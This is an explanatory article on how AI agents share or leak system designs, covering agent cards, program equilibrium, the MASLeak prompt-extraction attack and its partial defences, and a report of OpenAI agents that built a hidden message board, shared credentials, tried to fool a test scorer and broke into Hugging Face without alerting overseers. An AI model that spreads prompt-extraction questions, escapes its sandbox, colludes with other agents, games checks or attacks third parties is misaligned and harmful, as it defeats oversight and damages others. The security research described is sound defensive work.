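# How AI agents share system designs with one another, and how the spread of harmful designs is prevented

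## What counts as a design, and how it can leave an AI system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. By itself it can only write, but tools let it open files, run code, search the web or send messages. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if the tests fail.

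AI agents increasingly deal with other agents as well as with people. In early 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, but expected them to become common as more organisations used agents. Agents that work together exchange messages, files and code. Most of this traffic is routine, but some is design material, meaning information about how to build or run an AI system, or instructions for making something that could do harm. The worry is that such material will reach people or machines that should not have it. However, agents that share nothing cannot cooperate, and defenders cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

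### The parts of an agent

Every agent is built on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download.

Along with the model's weights, an agent product usually includes a system prompt written by the company that runs it. This is a block of instructions and facts that the model receives before anything the user types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for the company's Claude models use this text to supply the current date and to encourage certain habits, such as a standard format for code snippets.

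An agent may also have skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, that it loads to gain new abilities. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill for working with PDF documents. The skill's main file holds general instructions, a second file covers filling in forms, and a small program extracts the form fields from a document. At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and a short description of each skill, and it opens the rest when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* estimates that a skill's main file typically takes up only about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). A skill is a folder of files, so one agent can pass it to another as easily as any other document.

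### Four kinds of design

People use the word "design" for several quite different things in this setting, and the differences in size alone are enormous.

Model weights are the bulkiest kind of design. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion learned numbers. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Sending a copy at 100 megabits a second would take about a day and a half. This size gives some protection to weights that a developer wants to keep secret, because nobody can memorise them and someone could notice a transfer that large.

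Know-how, meaning the techniques, recipes and design knowledge for building or improving AI systems, has no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". It ranges from a tuning trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences to a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. A training recipe, the combination of techniques and settings used to train a model, often exists at once as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who worked it out, and a thief needs only one of these. Even the most valuable ideas can be short. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an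 overheard phone call.

An agent specification is the system prompt, instructions, tools and arrangement of agents that turn a model into a working product. For example, the prompt that Anthropic published in June 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5 runs to about 22,000 characters and covers topics such as tone, requests for malicious code, and how to handle questions about recent events. (Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) has the full text in English under a Russian heading.) The software around a model can be much longer than its prompt. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company accidentally released in March 2026, contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge*.

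The line between know-how and specifications is blurry, and RAND counts the software built around a model as know-how. Separating them is still useful in practice because a model can read its system prompt in every conversation, but can read a training recipe only if somebody has given the agent access to one.

A harmful design is one whose use can cause serious harm, such as an exploit, malware, a weapon or an AI system built to do damage. It need not describe the AI system it comes from, which may produce or find it while working. In 2026, researchers using an AI tool called Xint Code discovered a flaw, which they named Copy Fail, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. heise online's *Copy Fail* reported that a 732-byte script was enough to give an ordinary user of an affected machine full control over it. The script is the length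 of a short paragraph and would fit into almost any message one agent might send another.

Some files belong under more than one heading. A skill that equips an agent to break into company networks, for example, is both part of an agent specification and a harmful design.

### Four ways out

The operator of an AI system, the company or person running it, often shares a design deliberately. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its consumer apps. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3, so anyone can download the model, adjust it and run it on their own machines (Leung, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, 2026). Skills exist largely for sharing, and Anthropic has made the format an open standard so that the same skill can work on different platforms. The danger of deliberate sharing is that an operator may not foresee what others will do with the design.

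A person can also get a design out of an AI system simply by asking the model about it. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked the model Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which no longer appeared in the published prompt. The model described the rules for using the tool and said they came from further blocks of instructions outside the published text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remained unpublished. A model can describe its own instructions incorrectly, however, and he had no official text to check its account against.

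An agent may pass material to another agent without being asked. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test (summarised in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation*, 2026).

Finally, people steal designs, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password, recruiting an insider, or reading a screen through a window. RAND grades defences against such thieves on five security levels. Moving data out of a system without authorisation is called exfiltration. A person can plan the theft and have an agent send the data. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct Claude to exfiltrate data, and advises users to install skills only from sources they trust and to read through anything else before using it.

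Plain accidents fit none of these descriptions. The Claude Code release was a packaging mistake by staff and involved no questioner, thief or decision by an agent. The distinctions are still useful because the defences differ. Strong server security may stop a thief, but it does not stop an agent that is authorised to open a file from revealing too much when it answers a question.

### The coding agent and the contractor's agent

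Suppose a company that trains its own AI models hires a contractor to build a program that displays the results of training runs, and both use AI agents. The company's coding agent works in a code repository that contains an unpublished training recipe, which lets the company train models with much less computing power than its competitors need. The contractor's agent sends a message asking for "the specification" of the shared project. It needs only a two-page description of the format in which the results arrive.

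Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a similar story about people, in which a researcher asks a colleague about a training recipe and the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. If both were agents, the same thing could happen without any person reading the exchange.

The problem begins before the message arrives, when the company gives its agent access to the whole repository. The company does this because sorting thousands of files by sensitivity takes time and the agent sometimes has to launch training runs. As a result, the agent can open the recipe while working on the contractor's project, even though the project does not require it.

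The request itself is ambiguous. "The specification" probably means the description of the results format, but it could also mean the recipe, particularly if an engineer once saved it under a name like "training spec", or the coding agent's own system prompt and tools. It may also be unclear who is asking. The message might come from the contractor's agent acting as it should, from an agent that a malicious skill has redirected, or from a stranger who has taken over the contractor's account.

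Next, the coding agent searches the repository for an answer. If it finds and opens the recipe, the contents become part of the working text the agent uses to write everything that follows. The recipe can then appear in a later reply, even one about something else.

The agent could leak the recipe by attaching the file to its reply. It could also send the correct two pages and add a helpful two-sentence note on why the results look unusual in the first hours of training. If the reason is the company's secret technique, the note reveals it, and a filter that blocks the recipe file would not catch the note. Unless somebody reviews outgoing messages, the company may never find out.

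Even if nobody intends harm, the contractor's agent may save or forward whatever it receives. It might put the text in the contractor's repository, write it into notes for future sessions, turn it into a skill, or send it to a subcontractor's agent that is waiting for the same information.

How the recipe leaves depends on small details of the story. If a manager had approved sending it, this would be intended sharing. If the contractor's agent had kept asking follow-up questions until it had the details, this would be extraction by questioning. With the helpful note, an agent shares the recipe on its own initiative, while a stranger using the contractor's account steals it. The contractor's side ends up with the same recipe each time, but the company would have needed a different precaution to prevent each case.

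### Why a disclosed design cannot be recalled

Security specialists usually name three aims for protecting information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data, and availability means that the data is there when its users need it. The third, confidentiality, is at stake here. *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the official definition: "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". This is difficult because, as the guide explains, all data exists for some people or systems to use. A company could keep its training recipe perfectly secret by locking it away from everyone, but then nobody could train a model with it.

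Confidentiality also differs from integrity in what an organisation can do after a failure. If an intruder corrupts a database, the owner can restore an earlier copy. But once an unauthorised person holds secret digital data, there is no guaranteed way to get every copy back. Fisher and colleagues conclude that the organisation can then only reduce the harm and improve its defences.

After the code for Claude Code leaked, Anthropic used copyright requests to have more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, the main website for sharing code. By then, one programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Know-how is even harder to take back, because a person who understands a technique can use it without keeping any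 files.

This is why people who study dangerous technologies pay so much attention to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders by theft, leak, copying or release. Agents may speed it up. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems are easy to duplicate because they are software, so an operator could make many copies of an agent that has a design in its stored notes, and every copy would have the design too.

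A design that cannot be recalled may still lose its value. The Copy Fail script stops working on a machine once the administrator has repaired the flaw, and a company can rewrite a system prompt that has become public. Some training techniques give their inventors an advantage for only a few weeks before other people discover them or find something better, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some techniques could stay uniquely valuable for years. Copied weights, by contrast, keep working no matter how much the developer changes the original model. The company in the example could ask the contractor to delete the recipe, and the contractor might well agree, but neither could be sure where the contractor's agent had already sent it.

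## Why AI agents disclose their specifications, and how much can be drawn out of them

Agents that work for different organisations have to disclose something about themselves before they can communicate. In the earlier example, the contractor's agent could not message the company's coding agent until it knew that the coding agent existed, what it could do and how to reach it. Most operators would prefer to disclose only a short public description, but game theory gives a reason to reveal far more, up to an agent's full source code. Experiments on multi-agent applications also suggest that outsiders can often obtain much of the specification without permission.

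### The agent card

Many developers use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for the public description. A2A is a set of rules for how one agent finds another and gives it work. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support it.

An agent that follows the protocol publishes an agent card, a short file that describes the agent to programs that might use it. The file sits at a fixed location on the operator's web domain, so another agent that knows the domain can fetch the card without asking anyone. The table below shows an invented card for the company's coding agent. The fields come from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* marks which are required.

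| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| name (required) | A name that people can read | Training Results Agent |
| description (required) | What the agent is for | Answers questions about training results |
| version (required) | The version of the agent | 1.2.0 |
| supportedInterfaces (required) | Where the agent accepts messages, and in which formats, in order of preference | One address on the company's server |
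| capabilities (required) | Optional features of the protocol that the agent supports | Progress updates during a task; an extended card |
| defaultInputModes and defaultOutputModes (required) | The kinds of data the agent accepts and returns | Plain text and structured data |
| skills (required) | Things the agent can do, each with an identifier, name, description and keywords | "Explain results format": describes each column of a results file |
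| provider | The organisation behind the agent | The company's name and website |
| securitySchemes and securityRequirements | How a caller must prove its identity | Login through the company's identity service |
| signatures | Digital signatures on the card | One signature by the company |
| documentationUrl and iconUrl | Links to a manual and a picture | Left out |

A skill on an agent card describes an ability but is not a package that another agent could load. Ghumare points out that an agent reads these descriptions when choosing where to send a task, so an operator who wants work has a commercial reason to describe its agent's abilities in some detail.

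A signature lets the reader check that the card came from the named provider and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the agent can do what the card describes or will behave well.

An operator can also offer an extended card to callers that have proved their identity, and can vary its contents by caller. The company might use one to tell the contractor's agent about a skill it does not advertise publicly. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends that the public card leave out credentials and internal implementation details, and that even the extended card leave out anything an attacker could exploit after a leak, such as internal service addresses.

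Everything else can stay private. The card has no field for a system prompt, and a caller does not need to know which model the other agent runs on, what it remembers, which tools it uses or how it plans. The caller sends a task, follows its status (such as "working" or "completed") and receives the result. The protocol's designers call this principle "opaque execution".

However, the protocol permits this privacy but does not enforce it. A message can carry text, files or structured data, so the coding agent could send its system prompt or the training recipe as easily as the two-page description of the results format. The specification requires an agent's server to check whether a caller may see a particular task, but not whether the reply contains a secret. That would take information-flow control, which uses sensitivity labels to decide where data may go.

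### Why an agent might reveal its source code

A card describes an agent, but another party cannot use it to verify how the agent will act. Sometimes the resulting lack of trust leaves everyone worse off, and in theory two agents can solve this problem by showing each other their code.

Suppose two companies each send an agent to a joint project, and each agent can share useful data or withhold it. Sharing helps the other side more than it hurts the sharer. The table lists the payoffs, with the first company's number first.

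| | Second agent shares | Second agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent shares, the first company earns 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If the second agent withholds, the first company earns 1 by withholding and nothing by sharing. So the first company does better by withholding in either case, and the same is true of the second. Both withhold and earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

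In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. A player could submit a program that shares if the other program's code is identical to its own and withholds otherwise.

If both companies submit this program, the texts match, both agents share, and each company earns 3. If the second company submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the first company's program withholds. The second company then earns 1 by withholding or 0 by sharing, both less than 3. Neither company can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the new game. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

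The cooperation depends on disclosure, which lets each company see in advance exactly how the other's program will respond to a change of plan. Publishing a card that promises to share with anyone who shares would not have the same effect, because the company could still withhold.

Mutual withholding is also stable, because if both companies submit "always withhold", neither can gain by switching to another program. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure for itself against a hostile opponent. In this game that amount is 1, so no equilibrium can leave one company with 0 while the other takes 5.

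### Cooperation between programs that are not identical

The matching rule is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, the texts differ and both companies fall back to earning 1. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text. Comparing what the programs do would be better, but no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

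A natural fix is for each program to run the other and copy its choice, but then the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by giving the program a small chance of sharing without running the other. If the chance is 5%, the chain between two such programs ends after about 20 steps on average, and each earlier step then copies the choice to share. Against such a program, one that always withholds would earn 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest, or 1.2 on average, compared with the 3 available from cooperation.

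Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced simulation with proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, shares if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will share with it, and otherwise withholds. This looks circular when two FairBots meet, because each will share only if it can prove that the other will.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove that a statement S is true whenever S has a proof, then the system can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots share. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and share, so S would be true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Each FairBot finds that proof, and both share.

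The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, so the approach fixes the main weakness of exact matching. FairBot also never shares with a program that withholds from it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. In the original argument, the programs could search for proofs without limit, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the result holds for programs that stop at a fixed proof length, if the limit is high enough.

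### How an opponent can exploit readable code

An opponent that can read a program's code can also search it for weaknesses. A program that always shares is the easiest to exploit, because anyone who reads it can withhold and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that exploits programs that always share but still cooperates with FairBot.

Sensible-looking precautions can also fail when an opponent can read them. A program might simulate its opponent for one second and, to avoid getting stuck, share if the simulation has not finished. An opponent that reads this rule can wait two seconds before withholding. Ordinary agent specifications can contain similar weaknesses. If a purchasing agent's system prompt allows it to pay up to $900, a seller's agent that has read the prompt has little reason to accept $700.

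In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code, and revise those programs over repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive. This suggests that models can use readable code, though not always to cooperate.

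It is less clear whether the theory applies to the agents themselves. The programs in these games are short, and their behaviour follows from their text. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model's weights, so even a complete system prompt does not settle what the agent will do. Nobody yet has a practical way to prove that one agent will cooperate with another. The other party would also need assurance that the agent was actually running the specification it had disclosed. For now, full disclosure makes more sense for a small program that enforces an agreement between two agents than for the agents themselves.

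### How a question can return with an application's instructions

Companies often hide their specifications for commercial reasons. An application that uses several agents might seem to hide them especially well. For example, one agent might collect a customer's requirements, a second write the code and a third test it. The customer writes only to the first agent and sees only the last one's output, while the prompts and messages in between stay on the company's server.

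In *MASLeak* (USENIX Security 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues showed that this arrangement hides much less than it appears to. Their attack recovers an application's own specification, rather than the private code that a coding assistant might reveal. The attacker knows the application's purpose but has no access to its internal messages and does not know which model it uses.

The idea comes from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. The attacker asks the first agent for its instructions and also gets it to repeat the question in its output. The second agent receives that output as ordinary work, so it answers the same question by adding its own instructions and passes everything along. The last agent's reply to the user can then contain the instructions of every agent in the application.

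Three things have to go right for any particular agent. The question has to reach it, the agent has to disclose its instructions, and those instructions have to survive the rest of the journey. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(question arrives) × P(agent discloses, if the question arrives) × P(answer survives, if the agent discloses)

If each of the three steps had a 90% chance of working, the attacker would get that agent's instructions about 73% of the time. Earlier methods for extracting prompts concentrated on the middle step because they targeted a single agent. Wang and colleagues adapted several of them to pass from agent to agent. On a scale from 0 to 1 for identifying the agents in an application, the best adapted method scored 0.16 and the new attack scored 0.96.

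The attack needed an average of 8.7 queries per application, few enough that a provider watching for unusual traffic would probably not notice it.

### What the attack recovered

Wang and colleagues generated 810 applications for the main test, covering software, finance and medicine. Each application had three to six agents in one of five fixed arrangements. They ran the applications on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

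| What the attack sought | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, similarity in meaning | 73 | 85 | 78 | 72 |
| System prompts, recovered word for word | 57 | 72 | 60 | 52 |
| Task instructions, similarity in meaning | 76 | 89 | 73 | 85 |
| Task instructions, recovered word for word | 64 | 80 | 60 | 67 |
| Tools, correctly identified | 35 | 57 | 71 | 44 |
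| Number of agents | 94 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Connections between agents, similarity | 87 | 90 | 89 | 89 |

The paper's summary reports average success rates of 87% for extracting system prompts and task instructions, and 92% for extracting the system's architecture. The 92% is fair, since the scores for the number of agents and their connections lie on either side of it. The 87% is more generous, because it matches only the results for GPT-4o, and only on similarity in meaning. Averaged over the four models, the attack recovered about 60% of system prompts and 68% of task instructions word for word.

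These averages also combine two different outcomes. The attack often returned nothing useful about an agent, but when it succeeded, the result was usually very accurate. With GPT-4o, the recovered system prompts were 99% similar in meaning to the originals. An attacker is therefore likely to get accurate copies of some agents' prompts and nothing useful from others.

A more serious limitation is that all four models date from 2024. The attack also worked on two further open models, but neither was among the strongest available in 2026. It is unclear whether newer models would leak more or less. GPT-4o leaked the most overall, which fits earlier findings that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they follow instructions better. However, its safety training also led it to refuse more often than the other models. When the attack failed on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it was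 more often because the information was lost before it reached the final answer.

The tests on real platforms were smaller. CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent applications, publishes official examples, and the attack scored 79% overall on ten of them. It scored 81% on ten applications hosted on Coze, a commercial platform. Results varied widely between applications. The attack recovered all the targeted information from a financial planning application on Coze, but scored only 23% on a CrewAI application for writing screenplays.

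Wang and colleagues recruited experts to build the "real" Coze applications, modelled on popular ones, and published them on the platform. Coze hides the specifications of its customers' applications, so the researchers could not have checked their results against them, and attacking other people's products would have raised ethical problems. The CrewAI examples were already public. The results show that the attack works through a commercial platform, but it was not tested against a company trying to keep its specification secret.

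### What a leaked specification is worth

To find out whether the stolen material was useful, Wang and colleagues rebuilt applications from it and gave the copies the same tasks as the originals. The outputs were 93% similar in meaning on average. GPT-5 also graded the answers from 0 to 5. With GPT-4o, the originals scored 3.94 and the copies 3.82. With Llama-3.1-70B, the copies scored slightly higher than the originals, at 2.10 against 2.02.

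A competitor could therefore save the effort of writing and testing the prompts. This would hurt a company whose product is mostly a set of good prompts much more than one that relies on a private database or its own model. Anthropic's willingness to publish its core prompts suggests that it does not regard them as its main advantage. The researchers considered only publicly available tools, because an attacker who learns the name of a private tool still does not have the program behind it. They also treat a specification's market value as a separate question from whether someone can extract it, and they did not try to estimate that value.

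A criminal could also use a copied specification to build a convincing imitation of a trusted service for phishing. Someone who knows an application's prompts and connections can design a more precise attack on it.

### Defences against extraction

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of writing prompts to make agents less likely to obey the attacker's question. One used special symbols to mark off incoming text as data. Another repeated the agent's real task after the incoming text, and the third warned the agent that malicious users might try to change its instructions. When every agent had one of these protections, the attack's overall score fell from 74% to between 45% and 50%, which still left an attacker with much of the specification. Protecting only the first agent, which would be simpler, did not stop the attack.

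Detection worked less well. One method tested whether an agent could still follow a harmless instruction after reading a suspicious message. It caught about 27% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 5% of normal messages. A second method looked for text that was statistically unusual according to a language model. It did better than chance but was far from reliable.

Protecting every agent also more than doubled the average response time, and earlier research found that such defences reduce performance on ordinary tasks by more than 20%.

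Changing the messages between agents gave mixed results. Summarising long messages before passing them on reduced the similarity between the recovered and original task instructions from 82% to 49%, but for system prompts the similarity fell only from 76% to 66%. Filtering out messages that did not fit an expected format had a similar effect. Both methods can also remove details that the next agent needs.

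The attack is hard to prevent because it relies on the same abilities that make agents useful. An agent in the middle of an application has to read what the previous agent sent and act on it. Better refusals would help, but an operator who must keep something secret would be wiser to leave it out of the prompt.

### Working out how the agents are connected

Even if every agent refuses to reveal its prompt, an outsider may still work out which agents talk to which. Researchers call this pattern of connections the topology. It can be valuable even without the prompts, because a poor topology can make a group of agents perform worse than a single agent, and finding a good one takes time and computing power.

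*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes a method for inferring an application's topology from what its agents write. The method first asks questions that make the application reveal the intermediate agents' reasoning in its output. It then looks for links in meaning between these pieces of text, after correcting for similarities that don't come from a direct connection, such as those that arise because two agents are working on the same problem.

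The method scored an average of 0.87 and a maximum of 0.99 on a measure called AUC, where guessing would score 0.5. An AUC of 0.87 means that, given one connected and one unconnected pair of agents chosen at random, the method would rate the connected pair as more likely to be connected 87% of the time.

*WebWeaver* (2026) describes another attack, for an attacker who has taken over one agent inside the application. Because a simple keyword filter can block questions asking agents for their names, the method infers the connections between agents from the content of their conversations. It uses a trained model to fill in the parts of the network that the attacker cannot see.

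Defenders have responded by trying to mislead the attacker. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) proposes adding false structure to confuse an attacker who can only query the system from outside. *Illusion* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the attacker already has the messages between agents in the order they were sent. It tries to disguise how the agents are arranged without changing how the application behaves. Neither approach would protect the prompts.

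### How the arrangement affects leakage

The topology also affects how easily a secret travels from one agent to another. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Topology Matters*, using teams of four, five or six agents in six arrangements. One agent had a private document in its memory, and another tried to extract it over ten rounds of conversation.

In one example, the private document was an adoption certificate with a child's name, date of birth and identification number, all invented. The team had to answer a general question about the purpose of such numbers, which didn't require the document. Liu and colleagues first told the attacking agent openly to steal the information, but the models often refused, so in the main experiments they told the agent that it needed the details to complete the task. This resembles the earlier example, where the contractor's agent has an apparently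 good reason to ask for more.

The secret leaked more when agents had more connections, when the attacker was close to the agent that held it, or when that agent was in a central position. Most of the leakage happened in the first few rounds. Changing the underlying model changed the total leakage but not these broad patterns. Liu and colleagues recommend using few connections, or a hierarchy, and keeping agents with sensitive information far from those that might be compromised.

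This advice seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues. In an early version of their paper, Liu and colleagues found that a simple chain of agents gave the strongest protection, while Wang and colleagues found chains among the easiest arrangements to attack. The results probably differ because the attackers are in different positions. Wang and colleagues' attacker is outside the application and sees its final output, and a chain carries everything towards that output. Liu and colleagues' attacker is one of the agents, and in a chain the secret may have to pass through several others to reach it. Both groups found that connecting every agent to every other made leakage easy. Otherwise, the best arrangement depends on whether an operator is more worried about its customers or about one of its own agents.

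Liu and colleagues measured how readily personal data leaked, and designs may leak differently. Dates and locations leaked more readily than identity credentials and official identification numbers, possibly because models have learned to treat identification numbers as sensitive. A learning-rate setting from a secret training recipe looks like any other number, so an agent might share it even more readily.

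The arrangement of agents can also cause one of them to lose an instruction meant to protect a secret. *AgentCollabBench*, a set of tests presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covered four smaller models, including GPT 4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The arrangement explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in whether a piece of information survived several steps. Much of the loss occurred where one agent had to combine messages from several others, because it tended to drop a constraint that only a minority of them had mentioned. If one agent in the company's system passed on a warning to keep the training recipe internal, and three others passed on requests for more detail, the agent writing the reply to the contractor might not take the warning into account.

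## How tools and instructions spread from one agent to many

An agent that receives leaked material can post it where hundreds of other agents will read it, and each of them can use it and pass it on. Between May and July 2026, agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to work alone built a shared message board, filled it with credentials, tools and findings, and used these to break into another company.

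Two investigations describe what happened. OpenAI published a technical report that begins with the first messages in May. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It comes from a small outside team that spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and it focuses on July 7 to 13.

### A note asking for a file

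OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the company's other systems. An agent in a sandbox often has no internet access but still needs ordinary software, so OpenAI let its agents install packages from an internal store called Artifactory. Many of the agents used the same login.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a shared file store, for any other agent that might have a copy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one, and over time they added their own requests. Their login already allowed them to write files to the store. By May 26, agents had gained access to the internet, partly by using information posted there.

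OpenAI thinks the habit came from training its models to divide up work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. Some models seem to have applied that training even when the tool was switched off. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model most involved in the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during that run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

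### Why the board came back

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. Over the next eight days they used the board to share commands, their results, and credentials. OpenAI's staff noticed the board on June 27 while looking into a security alert, but advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic then became so heavy that Artifactory stopped working on July 4. OpenAI took the compromised system offline and switched to a fresh one, which wiped all the messages.

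OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new board.

Agents still tended to write messages after the old board was cleared. OpenAI had trained its main research model during the weeks when that board existed, so the model may have learned that other agents could be nearby and worth asking. METR found that agents started at least two boards on July 8. The agent that started the one that became popular did not know about the other, which was about five hours older.

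William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from this in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that if operators keep clearing away groups of cooperating agents, the groups that survive will tend to be the persistent and well-hidden ones. Anderson also writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which some of its staff had seen the board but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how important it was.

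### What the agents shared

The agents on the new board were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent stuck on one of them had a lot to gain from what other agents knew.

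Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the agents whose use of the board METR could trace in OpenAI's records ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. METR used automatic rules to sort most of the material by type, so the figures below are approximate.

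| Type of material | Number posted, July 7–13 |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Some of the files allowed one agent to continue another's work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent appeared with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder posted its research notes so that the newcomer could take over. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents into separate projects. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

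Smaller habits spread in the same way. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but no agent used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, set up its own mailbox and asked its peers to reply there. This second mailbox slowly gained users, and other agents began to make their own. One agent inspected a mailbox about seven minutes after it appeared and copied the idea. Its copy eventually held 124 entries.

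A mistaken belief also spread through the board. The agents quickly found an illegitimate way to work out the correct answers to their tasks, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so METR thinks the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on elaborate projects to deceive the nonexistent check. The attack on another company grew out of one of these projects.

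### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to find clues there about how ExploitGym was scored. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. (METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.)

Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its version. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. In total, about 700 agents took part.

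Sharing let agents use access that others had gained. One agent took a credential that another had recovered from Hugging Face's systems, used it in a separate test run to obtain cloud storage credentials, and reported to the board that these worked. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. In another run, an agent read stolen results that others had uploaded to a public page, so it did not need to access the compromised servers.

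By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

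Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway because others were doing it and the results might help everyone. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20.

The material on the board remained useful after the agents that posted it had gone. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found a stored key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used them to regain administrator control without repeating the earlier work. OpenAI has since hardened its research systems, but this case shows that what an agent has written can keep spreading after the agent is stopped.

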